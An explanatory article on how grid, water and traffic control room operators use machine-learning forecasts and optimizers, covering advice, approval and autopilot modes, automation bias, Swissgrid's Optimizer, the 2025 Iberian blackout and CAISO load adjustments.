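# Control Room Operators and Machine-Learning Forecasts in Power Grids and Water Systems

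## What operators do, and where forecasts and optimizers enter their work

Control room operators are the people on shift who run electricity grids, water systems and road networks in real time. From one room they watch a network that may cover a whole country, and they control it by switching equipment remotely or by sending instructions to power plants, pumping stations and road patrols. They have used computers for decades, and they now increasingly use machine-learning forecasts, which a program derives from patterns in past data, and optimizers, which are programs that search for the best action within stated limits. Some of these tools only advise, some prepare an action for the operator to approve, and some act by themselves while the operator watches. Whether the operator then actually remains in control, and whether the network always benefits, depends a good deal on how fast the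 network changes and how much of it the operator can see.

### A shift in the control room

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match demand at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current shows whether the two match. In Great Britain it stays at 50 hertz (Hz) when they do, falls when demand exceeds generation, and rises when demand is lower. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), Britain's grid company, keeps this balance from its Electricity National Control Centre (ENCC). NESO owns no lines. Engineers at a different company, National Grid, switch the high-voltage equipment from their own control room. They monitor over 7,000 km of overhead line, over 700 km of underground cable and more than 300 substations, according to National Grid's *our control centre*.

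NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes how the work is divided among teams by how far ahead they look. The demand forecasting team starts weeks in advance and refines its figures until 24 hours before delivery. The strategy team plans the period from 24 hours to four hours ahead, including which circuits and power plants will be available. The energy team handles the last four hours and sends the instructions.

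Dimple Shastri, one of the four people in an energy team, described the job during the COVID-19 pandemic in NESO's *A day in the life of an Assistant National Balancing Engineer*. Two assistant engineers, one for the north of the country and one for the south, tell power stations to raise or lower their output, start up or shut down. While holding the frequency, they also have to keep the flow on each line below its capacity, which limits the plants they can use. They can't get more power from a cheap station if the line from it is full. Wind and sun make the frequency more volatile and the shift busier. If the frequency climbs to 50.15 Hz, both engineers must act at once and independently, each taking 150 megawatts (MW) off the system, and they cut again if it stays too high. This rule is in effect automatic control carried out by people, since it leaves little to their judgement except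 the choice of plant.

Other engineers look after the network itself. A job advertisement, NESO's *System Operations Control Engineer*, lists voltage control, network reconfiguration, coordination of maintenance outages, and restoration after a fault. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators correct it area by area, switching equipment in or out or calling on a nearby generator. They also spend much of a quiet shift preparing for possible failures. The usual rule is that the grid must survive the sudden loss of any one major line or plant. Software simulates each such loss, and if the simulation shows that other equipment would overload, operators rearrange the network or the generation beforehand.

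Water systems usually change more slowly than power grids, and water can be stored in tanks. Operators in a water control room monitor reservoir levels, pumps, pressures and water quality measures such as cloudiness and chlorine. The reservoir that supplies a district often holds enough water for many hours of demand, so operators can fill it at night when electricity is cheap, and a pump can fail without customers noticing. At the treatment works, staff adjust chemical doses as rain changes the river water. Sewer operators have less time to react because a storm can fill the sewers in well under an hour. They use tanks, gates and pumps to minimize spills into rivers and streets. Dam operators balance storing water for later use against leaving enough empty space to hold a flood.

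In a traffic control room, operators watch cameras and road sensors, confirm suspected crashes, close lanes, set the speed limits on overhead signs and send out patrols. Several incidents can occur at once after a long stretch of routine work. According to *Automation and Human Factors*, the World Road Association (PIARC)'s guidance for designers, automation can keep operators from being overloaded, but too much of it leaves them bored, with too little to do.

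### From measurement to dispatch

The path from forecast to action is clearest in the power grid. It begins with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that carries measurements into the control room and commands out. Sensors, switches and meters send in voltages, frequency and power flows, a stream that *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) compares to a central nervous system. SCADA data arrive every few seconds. Phasor measurement units, which are faster instruments, take readings less than a second apart, as *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems* notes.

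Operators need forecasts because measurements show only present conditions and a large power station may take hours to start. NESO's forecasters combine weather data, demand curves from earlier years and expectations about behaviour, including the surge in demand around a televised football final, according to NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?*. They must also estimate the output of solar panels and small wind farms on local networks, which appears in the national control room only as lower demand. In Texas, the grid company ERCOT uses machine learning to forecast the energy left in batteries and the consumption of very large flexible customers. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), these forecasts extend two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and ERCOT updates them every hour.

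The grid company next sets its reserve, the capacity it holds ready in case forecasts are wrong or equipment fails. NESO sizes its reserve to the largest infeed, which is the most power the grid could lose from the loss of a single source. A larger reserve would be safer but would cost consumers more. ERCOT calculates how much reserve it needs once a year and acknowledges that the result can sometimes be too low to keep the grid reliable.

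The next task is dispatch, which means instructing plants, batteries and other equipment to change their output. In Britain, market participants submit prices every half hour for raising or lowering their output, and the energy team chooses the cheapest options that keep the system within its limits. In Texas, an optimizer recalculates dispatch for the whole system about every five minutes.

Suppose an optimizer has to meet a forecast demand of 800 MW from two plants at the lowest cost. Plant A offers up to 600 MW at £50 per megawatt-hour, and plant B up to 500 MW at £80. The optimizer minimises 50a + 80b, where a and b are the two outputs, on condition that a + b = 800 and that neither plant exceeds its maximum. The answer is 600 MW from A and 200 MW from B, at £46,000 an hour. If the line from A can carry only 450 MW, the optimizer adds that limit and shifts 150 MW to B, which raises the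 cost to £50,500 an hour. If demand turns out to be 860 MW, the system is 60 MW short because the forecast was too low, even though the optimizer solved its problem correctly. The frequency falls and reserve has to fill the gap.

An operator who sees the shortfall coming can either add 60 MW to the demand forecast before the optimizer runs, which is called a load adjustment, or leave the forecast alone and instruct plant B directly. Either takes minutes. The result appears in the frequency within seconds of the plants' response, in the forecast error once the period is over, and in the cost when the market settles.

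Shastri's team puts some power stations on frequency response, which means they change their output automatically as the grid's frequency moves. If a large generator fails, this response has to begin within seconds, before anyone could read an alarm and choose a remedy. Operators decide in advance how much response to hold, and they restore the balance afterwards.

### Forecasts, optimizers and combinations of the two

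The tools in this chain fail in different ways, so the differences between them matter to operators, though news reports and sales material tend to call them all AI.

A machine-learning forecast estimates what will happen and contains no instructions. ERCOT's battery forecast, for instance, averages seven models, most of them built from decision trees, which split past cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. A forecast can be wrong even when the software works correctly, and operators can't know whether it was right until the forecast time arrives.

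Engineers give a conventional optimizer prices, limits and the equations of power flow, and it computes the best solution to that problem. It does not learn from data. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), classifies the classic grid tasks of economic dispatch and unit commitment (choosing which plants to switch on) as conventional optimization. An optimizer typically fails by correctly solving a problem that was specified wrongly. When ERCOT examined odd prices in its real-time market, it traced most of them to errors in the dispatch optimizer's input data and found that some such problems could stay undetected for more than six months.

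The most common design feeds a learned forecast into a conventional optimizer. Other designs put the learning inside the optimizer. Stewart and colleagues describe neural networks that imitate a power-flow optimizer's results but run much faster, and hybrids in which a network proposes an action and a physics-based calculation checks it. In reinforcement learning, the program learns a whole policy by trial and error, normally on a simulated grid. They warn that a badly trained policy can violate the grid's limits, and that the simulator is only as good as the grid model behind it. The separate check is therefore especially useful to operators, who cannot inspect a neural network's reasoning in the minutes available but can see whether a proposed dispatch would overload a line.

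### What is common and what is rare

Forecasting is the established use of machine learning at utilities. Power systems adopted neural networks early, for short-term demand forecasts. In a survey behind L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out*, 62% of utilities reported using AI to forecast demand and 53% to monitor equipment and predict its maintenance. Because these figures are for companies, they don't show how many operators see such a forecast on shift or how much weight they give it. *Market Insight*, by the market analysts Verdantix, reports that adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning while real-time autonomous control remains limited.

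Tools that suggest an action to a transmission operator are much rarer. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries in 2022 and 2023 for *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. Its working group named managing overloaded lines and handling alarms as two of five promising uses. Marot (2024), in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, drew on a survey of 110 experts and concluded that grid companies would have to change their research and development before AI could advance faster without loss of safety. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, found that engineers still had little automated decision support and worked out remedies by experience and manual simulation. They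 name GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. It presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the operator.

ERCOT's own list shows the same boundary within one company. Its battery and large-customer forecasts are already running, but it has yet to build other ideas, including a faster, learned version of its power-flow optimizer and a language model that would recommend emergency actions.

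Most assistants based on language models are still pilots or demonstrations. California's grid company is trying one that reads outage reports, which operators otherwise sift by hand. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, showed an alarm assistant in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). An operator types a question in plain English and gets a table, a diagram and an explanation, and the latest version adds basic suggested actions. EPRI claims that the design eliminates hallucinations (invented answers), but its slides include only a demonstration and no error rate. Operators do need such help. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a research proposal for a similar assistant, describes operators who must move between several interfaces, choose data, run simulations and interpret the output under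 time pressure.

Fully autonomous optimization is still uncommon, which Stewart and colleagues attribute to caution about safety. Their main example of success is from local distribution in Louisiana, where the utility Entergy reportedly prevented 536 outages with a system that reads smart-meter data. Their account does not separate the effect of predicting which transformers are about to fail from that of rerouting power automatically, so it is hard to tell how much the automatic rerouting contributed.

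### How supervision fails

Nearly all these arrangements rely on a person to notice when the tool is wrong, and this can fail in several ways. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking, as when an operator leaves a demand forecast unchanged although the weather has visibly changed. The test for it is whether the operator catches the rare bad proposal. A high acceptance rate does not prove bias, since an operator with a very good tool should accept nearly everything. Unjustified distrust is the opposite error, in which operators reject or switch off a tool that performs better than they do.

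The other two problems build up slowly. An operator who no longer does the balancing loses awareness of the system's present state and has to reconstruct it before acting. Over months or years, the operator's balancing skill also fades. CIGRE's working group cites a similar warning from the World Economic Forum about over-reliance on technology and a shrinking role for human judgement in finance.

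The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators then mostly monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, which requires skills that fade without practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while novices make it swing around the target, and an expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. Yet a takeover usually happens when something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than normal operation. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must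 take over suddenly has no time to do this.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argues that the human monitor has "an impossible task" if the computer was installed because it makes decisions faster and using more factors than a person can. The operator cannot check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

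Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is a short theoretical paper about process plants and aircraft that draws on other people's experiments and a few observations. At one plant, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Bainbridge links this to the value people place on their own skill, so distrust of automation comes at least partly from how it has changed the job. In a study the paper cites, computer advice made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added work.

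Bainbridge's argument only partly fits today's grid control rooms. Shastri's 12-hour shift "flew by", and an engineer who sends instructions all day is not likely to forget how. The risk grows as an optimizer takes over the routine instructions and leaves people to handle the disturbances. Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response where a failure unfolds within seconds, and leaves manual action for processes that can wait several minutes while someone works out what is happening. Grid companies already divide the work in roughly this way with automatic frequency response.

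The remedies also have ironies. The most successful automatic systems rarely need a person, yet they may need the most spending on training. Written procedures cannot cover every case, so companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point from automation to training, procedures and design in general. It argues that all of them treat the variability of human performance as a fault to remove, although few of them would work without it.

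## Deciding what the tool may do without asking

Before a company uses a forecast or an optimizer in its control room, it has to decide which actions the software may take without an operator's consent. For example, a grid company might let an optimizer raise a battery's output by 20 MW on its own but require an operator's consent before the same optimizer shuts down a power station.

### Advice, approval and autopilot

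In advice mode, the tool informs or recommends, and the operator decides and acts. An operator who accepts a suggested remedy for an overloaded line still has to enter the commands or telephone the power station. In approval mode, the tool prepares the complete action and carries it out only if the operator accepts it, often with one click. In autopilot mode, the tool acts by itself while the operator watches and can stop it.

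The modes differ most when the operator does nothing, for example because they are busy with a call about another fault. In advice and approval modes, the network then stays as it is, which guards against a bad action by the tool. In autopilot mode, the tool acts anyway, which guards against the operator failing to act. Which danger is greater depends on the task.

Designers can combine the modes. An optimizer may run on autopilot for changes up to 50 MW and require approval for larger ones. A tool may also announce an action and proceed unless the operator objects within a minute. This is autopilot with a delay, although the screen looks much like approval mode.

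### Four tests for choosing a mode

The most basic test compares the time until harm with the time a person needs. An operator has to notice the problem, decide what to do and act, and the equipment then has to respond. Human control can work only if

notice + decide + act + equipment response < time until harm.

Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes before it sags dangerously. An operator takes two minutes to notice the overload, five to compare remedies and one to send an instruction, and the power station takes four minutes to respond. The total is 12 minutes, which leaves three to spare. If a second fault distracts the operator for five minutes, the remedy comes too late. The company should therefore base this calculation on times from a bad shift rather than an average one.

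Approval mode shortens the time needed to decide and act, but the operator still has to notice the request. A standing rule, such as the British one for high frequency, also saves time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a slower case, air traffic planning up to seven days before the flights, in which staff have ample time to review an automated recommendation.

A company also has to ask whether anyone can undo the action. A battery can switch from charging to discharging almost at once, but nobody can recover water that a dam has released. Small reversible actions can also add up to a result that is harder to reverse. If an optimizer discharges a battery a little too much all afternoon, each instruction looks harmless, yet the battery is empty when evening demand peaks.

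What a tool may do without asking also depends on how much harm a wrong action could cause. An optimizer that picks the more expensive of two power stations wastes some money, while one that overloads a line may start a chain of failures. A tool can run well for years before its first serious mistake, so its average losses are a poor guide to the risk of such failures. Engineers can instead set hard limits that the tool can't exceed in any mode.

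Finally, the decision depends on whether the operator could recognise the error with the information and time available. A separate calculation can reveal an overloaded line, but operators would find it much harder to see that a dispatch costs 3% more than the best of several thousand alternatives. If they can't recognise the errors, requiring their approval adds delay and shifts responsibility onto them without adding a check.

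For routine actions, a company can put these considerations into one rough calculation. Let p be the share of the tool's proposals that are wrong, d the chance that the operator catches a wrong one, C the cost of a wrong action, and W the average cost of asking, including delays and good proposals refused by mistake. Approval is worth having when

p × d × C > W.

If one proposal in 100 is wrong, a wrong action costs £50,000 and operators catch 60% of the wrong proposals, requiring approval saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × £50,000 = £300 per proposal. If asking costs £120, approval is worthwhile. If operators catch only 20%, the saving falls to £100 and approval costs more than it saves. The company must then improve the check or accept that the tool would do better without it. This calculation is of little use for a possible blackout, where the probability of a wrong proposal is unknown and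 the cost of a wrong action is enormous.

The tests can also conflict. Some dangers develop too fast for a person to respond, yet require an action that could do serious harm if it is wrong. The usual solution is to have people decide earlier. Operators can decide in the morning whether to arm an automatic scheme that disconnects a power station if a particular line fails, and engineers can test the scheme's settings without time pressure. Operators can also hold more reserve or lower the flow on a line, which gives them more time if something fails.

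### NERC's white paper

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the bulk power grid. In a November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, NERC distinguished three modes by how much the tool may do by itself and called the relationship between operator and tool a "contract".

The word "contract" is useful because it implies duties on both sides. A contract for a dispatch optimizer would have to state which measurements the optimizer relies on, how far it may move each plant, and when it must stop and hand control back. It would also have to state what the operator will check and how soon they will respond. If the contract leaves out the operator's duties, a company can easily assume the operator will pay more attention to the tool than their other work allows.

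NERC also warned that operators can start approving proposals out of habit. An operator who has accepted 200 sound proposals in a row has little reason to expect a fault in the next one, and reading it takes time from other work. In the calculation above, d then falls towards zero, even though the screen and the procedure stay the same and the log still records a human decision for every action. Response times give a partial warning. If a proposal takes a minute to read and the operator accepts it within two seconds, the operator has not checked it. A slow response is weaker evidence that the operator did check, because they may have been busy with something else.

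The white paper also draws on an industry survey. Such a survey can show what companies plan and worry about, but it is weak evidence about habitual clicking, because operators may not notice their own habit and managers mostly see the log.

None of this binds a grid company. NERC's *RSTC Definitions*, a guide to its technical committee's documents, says that white papers record technical concepts and explain why a practice may be needed. A reliability guideline suggests how to meet an objective, but it too is a recommendation. A new requirement begins with a formal request that defines its scope and its benefit to reliability. If NERC's standards committee accepts the request, the public comments on it, and a drafting team may then write the standard. The white paper could supply the technical argument for such a request.

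NERC does not appear to have published a successor on control-room AI in 2025 or 2026. Its guideline of May 2026 is about large electricity users such as data centres. *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that NERC had observed such customers cutting their demand, or making it swing rapidly, within seconds, which left operators little or no chance to respond. The guideline is voluntary and doesn't settle which mode a control-room tool should use, but it identifies a growing class of events that happen too fast for human control.

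The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has issued newer guidance on AI in industrial control. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) describes four principles for adopting AI without compromising safety, reliability or cybersecurity, beginning with understanding the technology and considering whether to use it at all. The guidance covers the security of industrial equipment in general.

### Human and AI roles in the AI4REALNET framework

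The framework of Leyli-abadi and colleagues comes from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The framework also has three modes, though they don't exactly match advice, approval and autopilot.

AI-assisted full human control, as the project calls it, is advice mode. The software collects and combines information, directs the operator's attention and may suggest good options, but the operator carries out every action.

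Joint human-AI decision-making goes beyond approval. The operator and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently, perhaps in parallel on the same task, so each has to know what the other is doing. Suppose supply will fall 60 MW short and the operator instructs a plant to cover it, while the tool independently discharges a battery by 60 MW. Each action is sensible alone, but together they leave the system with 60 MW too much. Leyli-abadi and colleagues therefore require communication in both directions. They suggest that the AI may need to offer specific advice that the operator can accept, reject or modify if the two are meant to learn from each other. Without the option to modify, the operator may have to reject a plan that is nearly right.

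Under full AI-based control, the AI provides simple functions that run by themselves, and the operator combines them to do a larger job. For example, an operator might tell the system to keep one line below 90% of its capacity, and the software would make the individual adjustments. If something goes wrong, the system must fall back to a lower level of automation where the operator can control the details.

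This fallback has to pass the time test too. It gives no protection if the failure does its damage in one minute and the operator needs ten to work out the state of the network. The operator may also be out of practice, as Bainbridge argued about process plants. A fast autopilot therefore needs a safe state that it can hold by itself until a person is ready to take over, such as keeping all plants at their last accepted output. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite an earlier design in which an AI agent warns the operator in advance when it has low confidence in its own action. That would help, though not in cases where the agent has high confidence in a wrong action.

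Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the division of roles between people and software to depend on the situation and on the abilities of both. They would also introduce more advanced modes gradually. TenneT's GridOptions tool works only in advice mode, and they want it to prove reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries a more advanced one. This order is sensible, but the framework is a design proposal. The project team applied it to GridOptions on paper and did not test whether it led operators to make better decisions.

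### Swissgrid's Optimizer

The Swiss grid company, Swissgrid, moved a tool from advice to autopilot for nearly the opposite reason. Operators were hardly using the advice.

The tool, called the Optimizer, deals with control energy, the extra or reduced generation that a grid company uses when supply and demand depart from their schedules. Operators must predict the size of the imbalance and buy control energy on the most favourable market. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that operators had the necessary data but often lacked the time to analyse it on a busy shift. The Optimizer, which grew out of several master's theses, predicts how much control energy the grid will soon need and selects the cheapest offers.

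Operators were sceptical of the prototype. They had activated control energy for decades and asked why a machine should suddenly do it better. They also found the tool time-consuming, so it added work when it was supposed to help. Swissgrid then brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate. Later the teams agreed to try full automation, explicitly to make the usage rate as high as possible, and they put the autopilot into operation between January and May 2025.

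The story shows that in advice mode, even good recommendations may go unused if reading and entering them takes longer than the operator's own decision. Automation removed that burden but didn't answer the operators' original question, because a usage rate measures how often people follow a tool, not whether they should. On autopilot, usage is close to 100% by design. The interns also raised the rate without necessarily changing any operator's opinion.

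Control energy is nevertheless a reasonable candidate for autopilot. The decisions are frequent, the operator can often correct an excessive activation with an opposite one, and any remaining imbalance soon shows up in the measurements. An unnecessarily expensive choice is much harder to spot, because it could persist for months without affecting the frequency.

The operators' remaining supervisory role is less clear. According to Steiner, they keep an overview and "regularly check and categorise the results". Because this review happens after the action, it can't stop the first bad activation, but it can catch a pattern of poor choices if someone compares them with the alternatives available at the time. Steiner also writes that the task is too complex for people to analyse in real time. If so, checking each choice as it happens is the impossible task that Bainbridge described.

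Steiner is Swissgrid's communication manager, and the account is the company's own. It gives no figures for errors, overrides or savings, and it doesn't explain when an operator should switch the Optimizer off. It is good evidence that operators neglected the advisory tool and that Swissgrid automated it quickly, but it is not evidence that the autopilot balances the grid better than the operators did. To show that, Swissgrid would need to compare the cost and the remaining imbalance under both arrangements in similar conditions, and count how often operators stepped in.

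### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Waiting for a person to act can make a system less safe, though caution about autopilot often rests on the opposite assumption. The blackout that cut off more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal is a strong example, because an important remedy depended on manual switching. Machine learning did not cause the blackout. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the official summary from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid companies, attributes it to a combination of oscillations, inadequate voltage control, rapid cuts in generation and generator disconnections.

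The problem was high voltage. Alternating current carries reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A lightly loaded transmission line supplies it, so voltages tend to rise when less power flows. Operators can lower them by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, and in Spain they did this by hand.

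The first warning signs came well before the collapse, with voltages varying noticeably by 10:30 that morning. Power and voltage then oscillated across the grid from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the 472-page final report, describes how operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines to calm the oscillations. This worked but also raised voltages, because the lines now carried less power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors during the low-voltage phases of the oscillations. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages were below 420 kilovolts (kV), the normal European upper limit.

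The voltage then began to rise at many points at once. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Because they operated at a fixed power factor, they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar of reactive power per MW of output, so a 500 MW cut removes about 100 Mvar of absorption just when the grid needs more.

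At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Plants near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16, removing 727 MW, and within the next two seconds another 928 MW disconnected in several provinces. Each loss raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. The last connection to France failed at 12:33:24.

| Period | Clock time | Length |
|---|---|---|
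| First oscillation to final voltage rise | 12:03:00 to 12:32:00 | 29 minutes |
| End of second oscillation to final voltage rise | 12:22:00 to 12:32:00 | 10 minutes |
| Final voltage rise to Granada disconnection | 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | 57 seconds |
| Granada disconnection to loss of synchronism with Europe | 12:32:57 to 12:33:19 | 22 seconds |
| Final voltage rise to complete collapse | 12:32:00 to 12:33:24 | 84 seconds |

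Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to notice the final rise, 60 seconds to choose a reactor and check the likely effect, and 30 seconds to connect it. That takes 120 seconds, longer than the whole collapse. Approval mode would hardly have helped. Even if a tool had prepared the switching and cut the decision to 15 seconds and the action to 10, the operator would have connected one reactor after 55 seconds, two seconds before the Granada disconnection, and one reactor might well have been too little.

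After taking 90 seconds to notice and decide, the same operator could have used the rest of the ten quiet minutes before 12:32 to connect 17 reactors one after another, at 30 seconds each. Operators did use part of this time. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the investigation, connecting reactors helped to stabilise the voltage until 12:32. By then about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest once the final voltage rise began.

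The need for more reactors is clearer in hindsight than it was at 12:32, when voltages were within limits and another oscillation might have pushed them down again. Still, EPRG (2026), from Cambridge's Energy Policy Research Group, stresses that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), concludes that the conditions were challenging but should have been manageable. It also notes that the measures against the oscillations were predefined, so operators made the voltage problem worse by following an established procedure. While voltages were within limits, operators needed a better warning of how little margin remained more than they needed faster switches. A forecasting tool might provide that warning, although a model trained on past events would have had no earlier European blackout of this kind to learn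 from.

Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV, which left little or no margin, because some generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kV and others up to 440 kV. Some disconnected earlier than the rules allowed, or did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. These disconnections were automatic, so much of the cascade consisted of machines working as people had set them, each protecting its own equipment at the expense of the grid.

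Other automatic systems failed to stop it. According to EPRG, transformers that adjust voltage automatically have built-in delays to avoid needless switching. The emergency schemes that disconnect customers when the frequency falls worked as designed, but they were meant for a shortage of generation. They could not correct excessive voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to unload the lines further, which can raise the voltage more. Letting a system act without asking is safer only if its designers anticipated the problem it will face.

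Power Magazine reports that the expert panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes the recommendation more cautiously, as advice that grid companies analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel did not assign liability. Spain's grid company, Red Eléctrica, insists that it "did not fail" and that it has already begun or completed many of the changes.

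Automatic reactors do well on the four tests. A person is too slow to act in the final minute, operators can disconnect a reactor again, and they can quickly see from the voltage whether the action helped. A wrong connection could do harm during an oscillation, when the voltage swings up and down, so the controller needs a delay or a way for operators to block it. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, but automating the existing reactors might not have been enough, because poor voltage control at power plants was also a major cause.

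The collapse took 84 seconds, but restoring the grid took more than 15 hours, so operators had time to think. They restarted some areas from local power stations and others through the connections to France and Morocco. When several local restarts failed, they brought in power from neighbouring areas instead. Telephone failures at power plants and local network companies slowed them down, as did small solar installations that they couldn't see or control. Portugal's grid was back by 00:22 and Spain's by about 04:00.

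## Using and adjusting a forecast

Operators can change an optimizer's dispatch by adjusting the demand forecast, without refusing any of the optimizer's instructions. This gives them considerable control over an automated system, but their adjustments are hard to judge afterwards because an extra 1,000 MW may correct a bad forecast or simply add a safety margin.

### Four responses to a doubtful forecast

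Suppose that at 3 p.m. the forecast for 7 p.m. demand is 40,000 MW, and the operator doubts it. The operator can switch to another model, make a load adjustment, hold more reserve or wait.

Switching models makes sense when the operator knows what is wrong with the current one. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026), slides that California's grid company presented in January, describes how bad data from one storage unit distorted the real-time demand forecast for a whole area. A model that does not use that unit's data would do better, while adding or subtracting megawatts would be guesswork. The Texas grid company publishes several demand forecasts side by side and marks the one in use. Operators risk picking whichever model did best in the last hour, which may have been luck. Averaging two models is often safer. If their errors are equally large and independent, the average's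 typical error is about 30% smaller than either model's. Models that use the same weather data tend to make similar errors, so the real gain is usually smaller.

A load adjustment is suitable when the operator knows the direction and rough size of the forecast error. For example, if the forecast assumes a steelworks will shut down for the evening, but its manager calls to say it will keep running, the operator can add the plant's 300 MW. The operator must remember to remove the adjustment once the model picks up the plant's load from live measurements, or the optimizer will count it twice.

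If the same error recurs every day, engineers should fix the model. CAISO (2026) warns that demand forecasts can be too low as very large customers connect, because the models were trained on data from years with lower demand. For those customers that have operating limits, it proposes adding their schedules to the forecast, as it can already do for large batteries on customers' premises.

When an operator doubts a forecast but can't tell whether it is too high or too low, adding reserve is better than adjusting the forecast. Under broken cloud, for example, solar output might be 500 MW above or below the forecast. An adjustment in the wrong direction would increase the error, while reserve that works in both directions covers either case. However, the reserve costs money even on days when nobody needs it.

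Operators lose little by waiting if better information will arrive before the last moment to act. A power station that takes three hours to start needs an instruction by four o'clock to help at seven, but a battery needs one only a few minutes before. The more batteries a grid has, the longer its operators can wait to see how cloud cover changes.

The right response also depends on which mistake costs more. If each megawatt of shortage costs nine times as much as a megawatt of surplus, the cheapest plan has enough capacity on 90% of occasions:

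cost of shortage / (cost of shortage + cost of surplus) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 500 MW, this plan is about 640 MW above the central forecast. An operator who adds 640 MW every evening therefore makes the forecast less accurate but lowers the cost of the plan, so accuracy alone can't show whether the adjustment was sensible.

### How much operators adjust in California

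CAISO has published unusually detailed figures on load adjustments, which it calls load conformance or imbalance conformance. Operators at PJM and MISO, two grid companies further east, make similar adjustments, called load bias and offset.

CAISO's real-time market runs in stages. An hour-ahead run schedules imports and exports, a 15-minute run decides which fast plants to start, and a 5-minute run sets their final output. Operators can adjust the demand forecast at each stage. CAISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), by its Department of Market Monitoring, shows that between 6 and 7 p.m. in 2025, operators added an average of about 1,400 MW to the forecast in the 15-minute run and 430 MW in the 5-minute run. The 15-minute adjustment is about 3% of that year's highest demand, which CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2025) gives as 44,434 MW.

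Evening adjustments in 2025 were about 400 MW lower than in 2023 and 2024, but the highest hourly average for morning adjustments rose from about 70 MW in 2024 to 770 MW in 2025. Individual adjustments could be much larger. Most midday adjustments above 2,500 MW came on 14 and 15 March 2025, when solar output was unusually low, and most of the extreme evening ones came during a record heat wave in late May.

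Operators can also make adjustments the day before. After the day-ahead market closes, a further calculation checks whether enough plants will be available, and operators can raise the demand figure it uses. The table gives the average adjustments from the market monitor's annual report, CAISO's April 2026 *Market Performance and Planning Forum*, and Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*.

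| Stage | Period | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute run, 6 to 7 p.m. | 2025 | 1,400 MW |
| 5-minute run, 6 to 7 p.m. | 2025 | 430 MW |
| Hour-ahead run, peak hours | January and February 2025 | 1,400 MW |
| Hour-ahead run, peak hours | January and February 2026 | 50 MW |
| Day-ahead check, all hours | July 2025 | 835 MW |
| Day-ahead check, all hours | July 2026 | 125 MW |

Unlike operators in California, those in most other western areas that share the real-time market adjust the 5-minute run more than the 15-minute run. A late adjustment mainly corrects a mismatch that operators can already see, while an early one also brings in plants and imports that they may need later.

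### Correction or hidden reserve

Operators argue that they need to adjust forecasts because the models have limits. A plant may produce less than scheduled, or a heat wave may raise demand beyond anything in recent data, and an operator who sees this has to act before the next model update. CAISO also says that an adjustment can cover concerns that the market does not capture. The federal energy regulator approved tariff wording that describes the practice, according to RTO Insider's *FERC OKs CAISO 'Load Conformance' Practices*.

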